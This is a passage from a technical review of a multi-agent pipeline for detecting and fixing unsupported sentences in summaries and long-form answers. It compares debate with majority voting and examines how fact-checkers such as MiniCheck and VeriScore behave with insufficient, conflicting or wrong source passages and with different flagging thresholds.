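Models trained on different data tend to make different mistakes, so each might catch what the other misses. To see where mixing models helps, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, sorted test questions by whether debates among copies of GPT-4o-mini, debates among copies of Llama 3.1 70B, both or neither got them right. Mixing the two models in a debate helped mainly on questions that exactly one of them could solve. If neither could, the mixture rarely found the answer.

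When two detectors disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must be right, and the debate only has to work out which. The recipe's detection debates on summaries apparently failed to do this, since the labels the models settled by debating were hardly more accurate than coin tosses.

The mixed pair, GPT-4o and Claude, was more accurate than either model alone. This is puzzling because a pair's expected accuracy is the average of its two members' accuracies if a coin toss settles every disagreement.

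One possible explanation is that disputes tend to end with the label "unsupported". In an invented set of 300 sentences, 60 are unsupported, and the models disagree on 20, of which 8 are unsupported. Settling the disputes by coin toss would, on average, label 4 of the 8 unsupported sentences and 6 of the 12 supported ones correctly. Always choosing "unsupported" would label all 8 correctly and none of the 12. Balanced accuracy on the disputed sentences is 50% either way. Over the whole set, though, always choosing "unsupported" catches 4 more of the 60 unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 6 more of the 240 supported ones, which raises balanced accuracy by about 2 points.

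The published figures do not show how the disputes ended, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, flagging every sentence that either model flags would give the same result without any debate.

A weak partner adds little to a debate. Pairing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B, which was about ten points worse at detection, gave a slightly lower detection score than GPT-4o alone. Critiques also got slightly worse, with the pair describing the right error in 93.8% of cases, compared with 95.1% for GPT-4o alone and 67.2% for Llama alone. Debate greatly improved on Llama's results, but a user with access to GPT-4o would do slightly better using it alone.

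Results for other small models are less consistent. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that mixed two models of seven or eight billion parameters did worse than teams made up only of the better model in six of eight comparisons. On hard arithmetic problems, a team of Qwen and Llama models got 33.7% right, while an all-Qwen team got 58.8%. But a team of Llama and Ministral models got 62.0% on the same problems, compared with 39.3% for the all-Llama team and 20.7% for the all-Ministral team. Whether mixing helps evidently depends on more than the models being similar in strength.

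### Debate against voting

Wan and colleagues compare debate with a single model answering once. Debate uses more computation, so a fairer comparison would use the same amount to generate independent answers and take the most common one. Several research groups have run this fairer comparison, mostly on questions with short, checkable answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat simply asking for an answer in 34 of 45 cases. But no method beat a single model told to reason step by step in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and a majority vote over several such step-by-step answers usually scored higher still. Mixing models improved debate. The simplest method averaged 76.7% with a mixture, against 74.3% and 69.9% with one kind of model, but one of the more elaborate methods did worse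 with a mixture (74.0%) than with GPT-4o-mini alone (75.7%).

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate. Five instances of a small Qwen model answered questions from seven benchmarks. A vote on their first answers averaged 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single instance. With a small Llama model, voting again scored higher than debate, at 72.4% against 69.9%.

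Choi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which can be illustrated with an urn holding six red balls and four blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. In a single run the share of red can drift a long way, but averaged over many runs it stays at 60%. In their model, red balls represent an agent's belief in the right answer, and every answer the agent reads adds a ball of that answer's colour. If pₜ is the belief after round t, its expected value given everything up to the previous round is pₜ₋₁, provided the other agents are on average as likely to be right. This makes the belief a martingale, so debate can bring the agents to agree without making them right more often. In a vote, by contrast, adding independent voters makes the right answer more and more likely to win if it is even slightly more common than any other.

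The martingale theory depends on the assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theory alongside one by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a majority vote under other conditions. Which theory applies to a given task has to be tested. Debate settled disputes over the detection labels at close to chance, so the martingale theory seems to describe that task better.

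Two larger comparisons from 2026 mostly agree. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary debate with a vote over five answers on seven text benchmarks. Debate scored between 0.2 points lower and 1.3 points higher, depending on the model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models, including several recent ones, and matched the number of generated answers exactly. Debate averaged 84.4% on four tasks and voting 84.8%, and nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Mixed teams overturned more wrong majorities than teams of identical models did (64% against 43%), but 80 three-model teams scored a point lower when they debated than when the same models voted.

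Neither result shows how debate affects long texts, which have no short answer to count. Ferreira and colleagues came closest to answering this, using biographies of computer scientists. Among the claims that judges could verify, 54.6% were correct when a model wrote alone and 55.6% after debate. Nine independently written biographies, scored as a pool, reached 64.6%, but a reader cannot use a pool of biographies as it stands. Choi and colleagues tried debate on a small set of news summaries and saw almost no change, but they measured word overlap with a reference summary, which is a poor measure of faithfulness.

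In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), teams of five different models scored higher for quality after debate than with voting on two sets of creative tasks (85.6 against 79.2, and 84.1 against 78.8), though their ideas became less varied. Critiques and revisions are also open-ended, so exchanging drafts might help with them even if it does not help with labels. However, in the recipe's own results on summaries, rewriting after reading another draft generally did worse than choosing between drafts.

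The recipe still lacks a control that compares the debate with a vote over several independent labels each from GPT-4o and Claude, using the same amount of computation. Until that comparison is made, the full recipe's small lead shows at most that extra computation helps. Newer models might shrink that lead further, because a stronger detector leaves fewer mistakes for the other model to catch.

### What "the recipe transfers" assumes

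Wan and colleagues conclude that the recipe generalises to long-form question answering. A rise from 76.7 to 82.0 supports that conclusion, in the sense that users would get better answers, only if five premises hold:

1. Checking an answer is the same task as checking a summary. WebGPT's hand-picked quotes made the two more alike than raw search results would have.
2. The detectors are as accurate on answers as on summaries. Linguists had labelled the summary sentences, but these answers had no comparable labels in the test, so the results don't show how many errors the detectors missed or how many sound sentences they flagged.
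3. The edits do no harm. The two scores cannot show whether an edit removed something the reader needed, and the paper does not report how much of each answer survived.
4. Unsupported statements were what was wrong with the answers. Nakano and colleagues told their raters to look for these first, but then to consider whether the answer dealt with the core question, whether it added anything helpful and whether it was coherent. The recipe works only on the first of these criteria.
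5. The scores measure faithfulness. An editor can raise the MiniCheck score of the answer about "bad" words by deleting its opening remark and its rhetorical question, and no reader would be any less misled.

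## Supporting context: what an answer is checked against

Wan and colleagues cite only one paper for the premise that checking an answer is the same task as checking a summary. That paper, by Xu and colleagues, used the similarity between the tasks as a reason to run an experiment. No factuality measure for long answers existed at the time, so Xu and colleagues borrowed QAFactEval, which was made for summaries. It turns the statements in a text into questions and compares the text's answers with the source's.

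The study tested QAFactEval on 149 pairs of answers, each with one written by a person and one by WebGPT. In 69% of the pairs, QAFactEval gave a higher score to the answer that human raters had judged more factual. Guessing would have matched the raters 50% of the time, and picking the longer answer 57%. No other automatic measure in the study did better on these pairs.

This is real but limited evidence that a tool for summaries can work on answers. Choosing between two whole answers is a much coarser judgement than labelling each sentence. The raters were also not experts, and Xu and colleagues note that they generally judged factuality by looking for the answers' statements in the evidence documents. If a document was wrong, the raters and QAFactEval would probably have made the same mistake. Xu and colleagues also warn that evidence documents "may not always be available or reliable".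 Summarisation mostly avoids this problem, because the document is always available and by convention counts as reliable.

### When one passage is not enough

For passages D₁ to Dₖ and a sentence c, let M(Dⱼ, c) be 1 if MiniCheck finds that passage Dⱼ supports the sentence and 0 if it does not. The sentence's label is the maximum of these values, so the sentence counts as supported if MiniCheck finds at least one passage that supports it.

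The rule relies on two assumptions stated in *MiniCheck*: the checker can verify each supported claim against a single document, and it can judge each sentence without seeing the ones before it.

An example adapted from Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, shows how the first assumption can fail. One passage mentions that Bob's mother is Alice. Another mentions that all of Alice's children were born in New York. An answer states that Bob was born in New York, which follows from the two passages together but from neither alone. With invented scores:

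| Text given to the checker | Score for "Bob was born in New York" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Passage about Bob's mother | 0.04 | unsupported |
| Passage about Alice's children | 0.22 | unsupported |
| Maximum of the two | 0.22 | unsupported |
| Both passages joined into one text | 0.95 | supported |

Splitting the sentence into smaller claims would not help, because it is already a single claim. It would help with a sentence like "Traffic and salt air both damage hangers", which makes two claims, each supported by a different passage.

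Joining the passages is the obvious remedy. MiniCheck mentions this but reports that it wasn't necessary for any dataset studied. It also says that none of those datasets requires evidence from several documents, so the checker's published accuracy is little guide to how well it handles sentences like the one about Bob.

Some evidence suggests that checking against one piece of text at a time is too strict. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) had people label the sentences of long answers as supported, partly supported or unsupported by the passages the writer had used. They also ran an automatic checker that compared each answer sentence with one source sentence at a time and kept the highest score. In all four settings where the writer had passages, the checker found support for fewer sentences than people did (91% against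 95%, 74% against 85%, 65% against 73%, and 60% against 61%). The human labels cover only 100 of the 271 questions, and the checker may have rejected sentences for other reasons, but the gap is in the direction we'd expect if it missed support spread across several source sentences.

The recipe's own detectors may avoid the problem, because their prompt has a single slot for a document and all the passages can go into it. WebGPT's quotes are short enough for this, with three or four extracts of roughly 100 words each in the data Chen and colleagues used. This is less practical with ten full web pages, where a model is more likely to overlook a detail.

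The second assumption, that each sentence can be read alone, also fits summaries better than answers. The MiniCheck paper used GPT-4 to rewrite sentences to make sense on their own, for example by replacing pronouns with names. This changed 57% of the claims in its set of long-form answers, but 33% in each half of TofuEval. In the bridge answer, "Salt air makes this worse" needs such a rewrite, since "this" refers to the cracking described just before it.

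This difference seems to do little harm so far. Rewriting left GPT-4's average accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered that of the best MiniCheck model. MiniCheck's developers suggest that models can guess what a sentence refers to when the passages are on the same subject. Rewriting can also make a sentence harder to support. "Salt air worsens the cracking of hangers" needs a passage that connects corrosion with cracking, while the original sentence might pass with a passage on corrosion alone.

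### The recipe without any context

Wan and colleagues also ran the pipelines on the long-form answers without supporting context. They scored this run with VeriScore, which searches the web for evidence.

| Setup | VeriScore | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 62.8 | – |
| Plain pipeline: GPT-4o at every step | 71.9 | 9.1 |
| Claude detects and critiques, GPT-4o edits | 71.4 | 8.6 |
| Two instances of GPT-4o at every step | 71.0 | 8.2 |
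| MAMM-Refine | 70.2 | 7.4 |

The recipe came last of the four pipelines. The paper's text gives its gain as 6.3 points, but the scores in its table differ by 7.4 points.

Without context, the models can rely only on what they learned in training. The detector can assess whether a sentence seems true but not whether the passages support it, and any fix the critic suggests also comes from its training. The run therefore mostly tests whether models from 2024 have learned more facts than the GPT-3 models that wrote the answers, which they unsurprisingly have.

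VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also measures something different from faithfulness. A language model first extracts the verifiable claims, leaving out content such as opinions and advice. A program then uses each claim as a Google query and collects up to ten results. Finally, a model reads these results together and labels the claim as supported or unsupported. Several results can therefore support a claim together, and the procedure skips the rhetorical questions that MiniCheck would mark down. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which is about making long answers more factual, uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

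The score measures whether an answer is accurate and says enough. If an answer has C claims and S of them are supported, its precision is P = S/C. Its recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the median number of claims in the answers under comparison. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when P and R are both high.

Suppose K is 10 and an answer makes ten claims, six of them supported. Precision, recall and the score are all 0.6. If an editor deletes the four unsupported claims, precision rises to 1 and the score to 0.75. If the editor replaces them with four supported claims, the score rises to 1. But if the editor deletes two supported claims along with the four unsupported ones, recall falls to 0.4 and the score to 0.57, below the original 0.6.

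This may be why the recipe did worst. If GPT-4o and Claude together flag more sentences than GPT-4o does alone, the editor probably deletes more, including some sound claims. VeriScore penalises those deletions, but MiniCheck would not. But the four pipelines are within 1.7 points of each other on 100 answers, so the order could easily be chance. The results give no sign that a second model helps when neither model has a source to consult.

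### Errors that show without the source

A detector can also do well on answers while hardly using the context. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a small detector on HaluEval, a collection of 30,000 summaries, short answers and dialogue replies. Half are faithful, and ChatGPT wrote the other half with deliberate errors. Chundru and Biswas then removed the source from the test items, leaving only the prompt and the response.

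On summaries, the detector's F1, calculated here from its precision and recall, fell from 0.96 to 0.73. Flagging every text in a half-faulty set would score 0.67, so the detector had lost most of its advantage over doing that. F1 fell much less on short answers, from 0.97 to 0.96, and on dialogue, from 0.82 to 0.79.

The detector needed the source for summaries but hardly needed it for answers, more likely because the errors were artificial than because the two tasks are very different. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the false answers contain implausible names or numbers that are noticeable from the question alone. The detector had also trained on 21,000 texts from the same collection, so it may have learned how ChatGPT writes when asked for a wrong answer. Such habits are easier to detect in a short answer, which has little other text to obscure them.

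The detector's results on SciFact, a collection of biomedical claims, also fit this explanation. It did barely better than chance and labelled nearly all the claims as hallucinated. Unfamiliar vocabulary probably contributed too.

The result is weak evidence about the recipe, because models' unprompted errors are usually more plausible than planted ones and HaluEval has no long-form answers. But it does suggest running the recipe's detectors on the same answers with the passages removed or replaced with unrelated ones, as an easy test. If the labels hardly changed, GPT-4o and Claude would be judging the sentences from memory.

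### The same writer with different passages

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much the passages matter, because they gave the same model different passages for the same questions. For each of 271 "Explain Like I'm Five" questions from WebGPT's test set, they gave GPT-3.5 four sets of passages. One set came from WebGPT, one from people who had searched for evidence, and one from an ordinary Bing search. The fourth contained WebGPT's passages for a different question.

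| Passages given to GPT-3.5 | Enough to answer the question | Sentences supported, automatic checker | Sentences supported, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's quotes | 85% | 74% | 85% |
| Passages people collected | 50% | 65% | 73% |
| Bing search results | 45% | 49% | – |
| Passages for another question | – | 5% | – |

The first column of figures is rough because it comes from only 20 questions. The human labels come from SALAD, a dataset that Chen and colleagues built from six combinations of writer and passages. Three annotators labelled each item, and their agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect, so people can label long answers quite consistently.

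Bing's results are the closest of the four to what an ordinary RAG system retrieves, and they supported GPT-3.5's answers far less than WebGPT's quotes did. Wan and colleagues tested the recipe on WebGPT's quotes, the most favourable passages in this comparison. With ordinary search results, the recipe would have more sentences to flag and less material to repair them with.

Support also depends on which model writes the answer. When WebGPT's largest model wrote from its own quotes, annotators found 95% of the sentences supported, compared with 61% for Alpaca, a small open model using the same quotes. At 95%, a refinement pipeline would have only about one sentence in twenty to fix. The answers in the recipe's test started lower, with a MiniCheck score of 76.7, probably because most came from weaker versions of WebGPT and because MiniCheck also gives low scores to sentences that make no factual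 claim.

Chen and colleagues also examined why sentences were unsupported. In 54% of cases, the passages did not contain the answer to the question. In 72%, the sentence stated something that was not in the passages, and in 14% it combined passages incorrectly. These categories overlap. An editor can usually repair an incorrect combination using the passages. These errors were relatively more common in WebGPT's own answers than in those of other models, so the recipe's test data probably contained an unusually large share of repairable errors.

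### Silent and irrelevant passages

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if it contains enough information to construct a plausible answer. Sufficiency depends on the question and the passages, so it can be judged before anyone writes an answer, whereas support is judged for a particular statement. After an editor deletes the sentence about sensors from the bridge answer, the passages support everything that remains, but they are still insufficient for the question about catching cracks early, which a detector that labels sentences cannot detect.

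Passages often lack the information needed to answer the question. Joren and colleagues found that 55% of the questions in Musique, a collection of questions that require several facts, had insufficient passages. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge sufficiency because it had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Models often answer even when the passages are insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions when it had no passages, but only 52% when it had some. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 100% to 19%. Depending on the model and dataset, the stronger models answered 35–62% of questions correctly with insufficient passages, sometimes by guessing and sometimes by supplying a missing fact from memory. The questions had short answers, so the rates may differ for long ones.

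The recipe would flag such answers whether or not they were true. As with the sentence about sensors, the editor could then delete the flagged sentence, weaken it until the passages support it, or insert something else from memory.

A sufficiency check before detection could send questions with insufficient passages back to the search step. Joren and colleagues warn against declining to answer whenever the passages are insufficient, because that would discard many correct answers. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to answer, which led to a 2–10% increase in the share of given answers that were correct.

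Irrelevant passages are an extreme form of the same problem. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 passages for another question, its answers were much like those it wrote with no passages. Ignoring irrelevant passages is sensible, but the recipe would fail on such answers. Only 5% of the sentences were supported, so the detector would flag nearly the whole answer, and an editor that followed the critiques would delete almost all of it.

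One irrelevant passage among several good ones does much less damage. Under the maximum rule, its low scores don't affect the label. But each added passage gives the checker another chance to accept a sentence by mistake, because it can raise the maximum but never lower it. Chen and colleagues' checker accepted roughly 3–7% of sentences based on three or four irrelevant passages.

### Passages that disagree or are wrong

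Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) point out in *EvidentialRAG* that most retrieval systems still treat their passages as consistent with one another. Passages can disagree because one is out of date or mistaken, because the question is ambiguous, or because nobody knows the answer.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, argue that the right response depends on why the passages conflict. If some passages are outdated, the answer should use the newest. If experts disagree, it should describe the disagreement neutrally. If the passages answer different versions of the question, it should combine those answers. If one passage is wrong, the answer should ignore that passage. Annotators applied these categories to Google results for 458 questions and found that 297 required the writer to reconcile different answers. Cattan and colleagues had chosen questions likely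 to produce conflicts, so ordinary searches would show fewer.

One question was how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage. Depending on their date, the retrieved pages give the number as 35, 37 or 38. Under the maximum rule, an answer giving any of these numbers is supported, because one page agrees with it and the others don't count against it. VeriScore treats a claim as unsupported if any search result contradicts part of it, so none of the three answers would count as supported.

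The recipe's detection prompt has no rule for conflicting passages. The test is whether the document states or implies the sentence, and a document made of joined passages may state both the sentence and its opposite. GPT-4o and Claude could reasonably disagree about the label, and a debate between them would not settle it because the prompt doesn't define which label is correct. If they accepted the sentence, an outdated number would stay in the answer. Cattan and colleagues found the same weakness in models that write answers, which were generally accurate and grounded in the passages but often handled the conflict wrongly.

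Short extracts can also create conflicts that the full pages would resolve. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. In the full articles, these dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. WebGPT's quotes are extracts too, so a detector given only the quotes may lack the context it needs.

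A wrong passage is more dangerous because it can lead the pipeline to make a true answer false. Season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* began on 4 April 2017, but one page in Cattan and colleagues' data gives 30 May, the date of the last episode. If the search returned only that page, the detector would flag the correct date, the critic would suggest the wrong one, and the editor would insert it, raising the MiniCheck score.

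Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, studied this problem by planting false documents. Two of the four researchers also worked on MAMM-Refine. Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 ambiguous questions with up to three valid answers each. Some of the documents for a question are irrelevant, and in others the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. A response counted as correct only if it gave every valid answer and none of the planted ones. Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions correctly when given all the documents together.

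They also tried a debate in which each model instance reads one document and defends what it finds there, while another model combines the results. This raised the score only to 34.4%, although it helped more on simpler datasets. In the recipe's debates, by contrast, both instances read the same text, so neither has independent evidence that a passage is wrong.

False passages can make a model's answers less accurate than having no passages at all. On another dataset with planted errors, GPT-4o-mini answered 31% of questions correctly from memory and 21% when given the documents. Planted errors exaggerate the everyday risk, though. Cattan and colleagues found misinformation in the search results for only 5 of their 458 questions and outdated information for 62, so outdated pages are probably the more common problem for a system that searches the open web.

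### What everyone knows

Some sentences lack support only because the passages leave out an obvious fact. One question in Chen and colleagues' data asks how money gets from a buyer's pocket through the stock market to a business. The model's answer mentioned that people can buy shares from a broker or through an online trading platform. The passages explained what shares are but not where to buy them, so the sentence counted as unsupported.

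Explanations for lay readers probably need more sentences of this kind than summaries do, since a summary can leave out background that the document leaves out. Such sentences may also be more common at the end of an answer, where writers tend to make general remarks. In SALAD, the last sentence was almost twice as likely to be unsupported as the others.

The recipe would probably flag the sentence about brokers, unless the detector applied a loose standard for what the passages imply. If the sentence were flagged, the critic would most likely suggest deleting it. A detector that followed the recipe's prompt exactly would reject the sentence, but the human labels in TofuEval did not count common knowledge as an error, so a detector that reproduced those labels perfectly would accept it.

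## Finding errors: detectors and thresholds across tasks

Wan and colleagues had no human labels for the 100 long-form answers, so the accuracy of GPT-4o's and Claude's labels is unknown. Other researchers have run the same detector on both summaries and answers. It usually does better than chance on both, but the type of text doesn't reliably predict how much better. The score below which a statement should count as unsupported may also not carry over from summaries to answers.

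### How MiniCheck learned to check

*MiniCheck* describes using GPT-4 to produce 14,000 artificial training examples, because real errors with human labels are expensive to collect. Half of these examples start from about 400 claims taken from Wikipedia. Suppose one claim is that the Marrow Bridge closed in March. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the claim only together, such as "The bridge closed on the day of the council's spring meeting" and "The council held its spring meeting on 3 March". It then writes a passage containing both sentences, which supports the claim, and other passages that omit one of them and usually don't support it. The training data therefore pairs the same claim with passages that differ in a single detail.

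The other half started from about 300 news articles. GPT-4 summarised each third of an article in one sentence. The developers then removed sentences from that third one at a time and relabelled the summary sentence according to what the remaining text still supported. They added 21,000 examples from an older collection of sentence pairs and trained a 770-million-parameter model on the mixture. Three of the researchers checked 80 of the artificial labels and found that about one in five was wrong.

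The artificial examples helped more with answers than with summaries, even though none of them involves answering a question. Without the news examples, balanced accuracy fell by 7.3 points on long-form answers and 7.5 points on answers from search engines, but by only 3.5 and 1.4 points on the two halves of TofuEval. This is good evidence that the skill transfers, because the model learned to check answers partly from one-sentence summaries of news.

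### Accuracy by dataset

The developers tested MiniCheck on ten human-labelled datasets, using a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. The results are from 2024, and the GPT-4 in the table is a version from January of that year.

| Dataset | Text checked | Average words of evidence | Unsupported | MiniCheck, balanced accuracy | GPT-4, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval, interviews | Summaries | 922 | 24% | 73.6 | 71.4 |
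| TofuEval, meetings | Summaries | 915 | 19% | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| LFQA | Long-form answers | 380 | 41% | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| ClaimVerify | Search engines' answers | 1,841 | 27% | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 506 | 20% | 59.0 | 59.2 |

MiniCheck's best and worst scores were both on sets of answers, with its scores on summaries in between. It scored 26 points higher on LFQA than on ExpertQA, a much larger gap than the one between either half of the TofuEval summaries and the ClaimVerify answers.

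LFQA, the set of labelled answers that Chen and colleagues built from "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, is probably easy because of how it was made. In two of their six combinations, the model wrote without any passages, and annotators then compared its answer with passages it had not been given. Many of the unsupported sentences must therefore have had little to do with the evidence. LFQA's passages are also short enough that they usually fit within the 500 or so words MiniCheck reads at a time, while TofuEval's transcripts have to be split into at least two pieces.

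All 18 checkers in the comparison, from small trained models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, scored between 52 and 60 on ExpertQA. Length does not explain these low scores, since the evidence averages only 506 words. Specialists in 32 fields wrote the questions, and some of the systems answered them from memory. The labels may be part of the problem, because strong and weak checkers did about equally badly. ExpertQA's annotators distinguished complete from partial support, but MiniCheck counted partial support as no support, which means many labels may depend on a fine judgement.

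"Question answering" covers many tasks that differ in difficulty. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detection methods, divides it into six: multiple choice, open questions, reading comprehension, questions that combine several documents, conversation, and answers based on a given context. High accuracy on one-word answers from a paragraph would be weak evidence of high accuracy on retrieval-augmented question answering.

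Results can differ even on the same dataset. On the smaller sample of TofuEval's meetings that Wan and colleagues used, MiniCheck scored 7.5 points lower than its developers reported, so a gap of a few points between two datasets could easily come from the choice of texts.

MiniCheck's developers have since added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, to the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. In *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, they report that a seven-billion-parameter successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, scored highest. Its maker, Bespoke Labs, gives its average as 77.4% in *Bespoke MiniCheck*, compared with 74.7% for the original MiniCheck on the first ten datasets. The models it beat include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the result doesn't show how it compares with the models of 2026.

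### One threshold, two flag rates

RAGTruth is especially useful here because it applies one set of labelling rules to three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and describing structured data such as a restaurant's details. Six models from 2023 wrote nearly 18,000 responses, and people marked any unsupported words in each. The test set has 900 responses per task, and 34.9% of these 2,700 responses contain at least one unsupported passage.

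In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) started with 916 responses that a first detector had flagged as faulty. A program split these into 7,926 claims, and the researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, whether the source supported each one. A claim's support score is the probability the model gave to "Yes", divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Every claim scoring below 0.5 was then deleted, replaced or rewritten.

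This threshold flagged 49.6% of the claims in answers for repair, compared with 34.3% of the claims in summaries. The median score was 0.562 for answers and 0.971 for summaries. A slightly stricter threshold of 0.6 would therefore have flagged more than half of the claims in answers, but the threshold would have to exceed 0.97 to flag that many in summaries.

These figures are not enough to establish that the verifier made more false alarms on answers. The first detector sent the verifier 134 of the 900 answers and 204 of the 900 summaries, so the selected answers may have been worse. Splitting a text into claims may also cause more problems for answers, because their sentences more often depend on the ones before them, and high uncertainty is reasonable for a claim that cannot be interpreted on its own.

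Mulakkayala and colleagues compared the verifier with the human labels only for the three tasks combined. Of the 6,921 claims they could match to the marked text, 1,206 contained something that people had marked as unsupported. The verifier flagged 2,584 claims, 1,035 of them correctly. Its recall (the share of faulty claims it caught) was 0.858, but its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was only 0.401.

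The detector wrongly flagged 27% of the sound claims. Its balanced accuracy, the usual measure, is about 79%, which is higher than MiniCheck's on either half of TofuEval. However, the annotators had accepted six out of ten of the claims it sent to repair. The true precision may be somewhat higher than the 40% this implies, since annotators miss errors too and the matching was approximate.

Changing the threshold would help only a little. Lowering it to 0.1 raises precision to 0.464 and reduces recall to 0.789. The verifier gave 1,098 sound claims a score below 0.1, so most of its false alarms were not borderline.

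### Why summaries are harder in other studies

Three studies from 2026 suggest the opposite. They mostly use AUROC to measure how well a detector ranks texts. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty text a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, had a language model read the source, the question and the response without writing anything. They averaged the numbers the model computes internally for each word of the response, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the average whether the response contained an error. On RAGTruth, with four reading models, they got AUROC scores of 0.858 to 0.870 on answers and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries. LettuceDetect, which is trained to mark individual unsupported words, scored 0.855 on answers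 and 0.746 on summaries.

Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, found a much wider gap. They used HaluEval, for which ChatGPT wrote the errors on request, to test methods that run on a laptop. The best method scored 0.873 on short answers but only 0.574 on summaries.

Truncating the source caused much of that gap. The checking model received only the first 800 characters, while the typical document behind a summary has about 3,460, so about three quarters of the evidence was missing. When Faujdar and Kadvani doubled the limit, the model's score rose from 0.567 to 0.629. When they split the document into pieces and checked each summary sentence against every piece, it rose to 0.683, at about twenty times the computation.

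The artificial errors probably explain much of what remains. On short answers, a program that counts shared word sequences scored 0.817 by treating more overlap with the source as a sign of error. ChatGPT's false answers evidently borrowed more of the source's wording than the true ones did. There is no reason to expect this pattern in mistakes that models make naturally. In summaries, ChatGPT changed small details within long texts that were otherwise faithful, so there was far less to detect. MiniCheck's developers had excluded HaluEval from their benchmark because they considered its errors unnatural.

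Neither explanation applies to the results of Rathmayr and colleagues, who used natural errors and did not truncate any text. RAGTruth's summaries are its shortest responses and have the longest sources, so a single wrong detail may be harder to find because there is more text to compare it with. Detectors can also use response length as a clue on answers, but not on summaries. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error, so ranking by length alone scores 0.712 on answers, compared with 0.515 on summaries. But length doesn't help with the descriptions of structured data either, and the classifier ranked those as well as it ranked answers. The cause of the remaining gap is unclear.

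The classifier's results on HaluEval suggest that the particular dataset matters more than the type of task. Rathmayr and colleagues trained it only on RAGTruth, which includes many summaries, yet on HaluEval it scored only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, compared with 0.837 to 0.943 on answers. Someone who tuned a detector on one set of summaries could not rely on it even for another set.

*OpenHalDet* offers weaker evidence in the same direction. In 50 of the 68 combinations of method and model, AUROC was lower on XSum, the BBC news summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, than on RAGTruth. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one of the strongest methods scored 80 out of 100 on RAGTruth and 68 on XSum. The comparison is loose because RAGTruth also includes summaries, and GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels by comparing responses with reference answers. Several methods also measure how uncertain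 the model was while writing, without using the source.

These findings do not contradict the flag rates of Mulakkayala and colleagues, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector gives every sound claim a support score of 0.45 and every faulty one 0.05. It ranks the claims perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all of them. A detector can therefore rank claims better in answers than in summaries and still raise more false alarms on answers at a threshold that suits summaries.

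A small set of labelled answers would be enough to choose a better threshold, and LLM-AggreFact recommends trying this for each dataset. Choosing a threshold for each of the ten datasets raised the average of SummaC-CV, an older checker for summaries, by 9.2 points, but MiniCheck's by only 0.4, because MiniCheck rarely gives middling scores. The detectors in the recipe answer only yes or no, so they have no threshold to adjust. The nearest equivalent would be to flag a sentence only if GPT-4o and Claude both reject it before they debate, which should reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

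### False alarms when errors are rare

Precision also depends on how common errors are, even if the detector stays the same. Let b be the share of items that are faulty, r the share of faulty items the detector catches, and f the share of sound items it wrongly flags. Then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

A detector that catches 85% of errors and wrongly flags 15% of sound items has a balanced accuracy of 85%, about the same as MiniCheck's on LFQA. The table shows how such a detector would perform on 2,000 items.

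| Faulty items | Errors caught | Sound items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 595 | 195 | 75% |
| 10% | 170 | 270 | 39% |
| 5% | 85 | 285 | 23% |

Three in four flags are correct when 35% of responses are faulty, roughly the share in RAGTruth, but most are wrong when the share is 10%. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar decline in practice. The best version of their classifier had an F1 of 0.763 over all of RAGTruth, but about 0.40 on the responses by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, of which about 10% were faulty.

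This matters for the recipe because its critic has to find fault with every sentence it receives. A pipeline that improves a weak model's answers may mostly make needless changes to those of a strong model. The GPT-3 models that wrote the 100 test answers made many mistakes, so the test conditions favoured the detectors.

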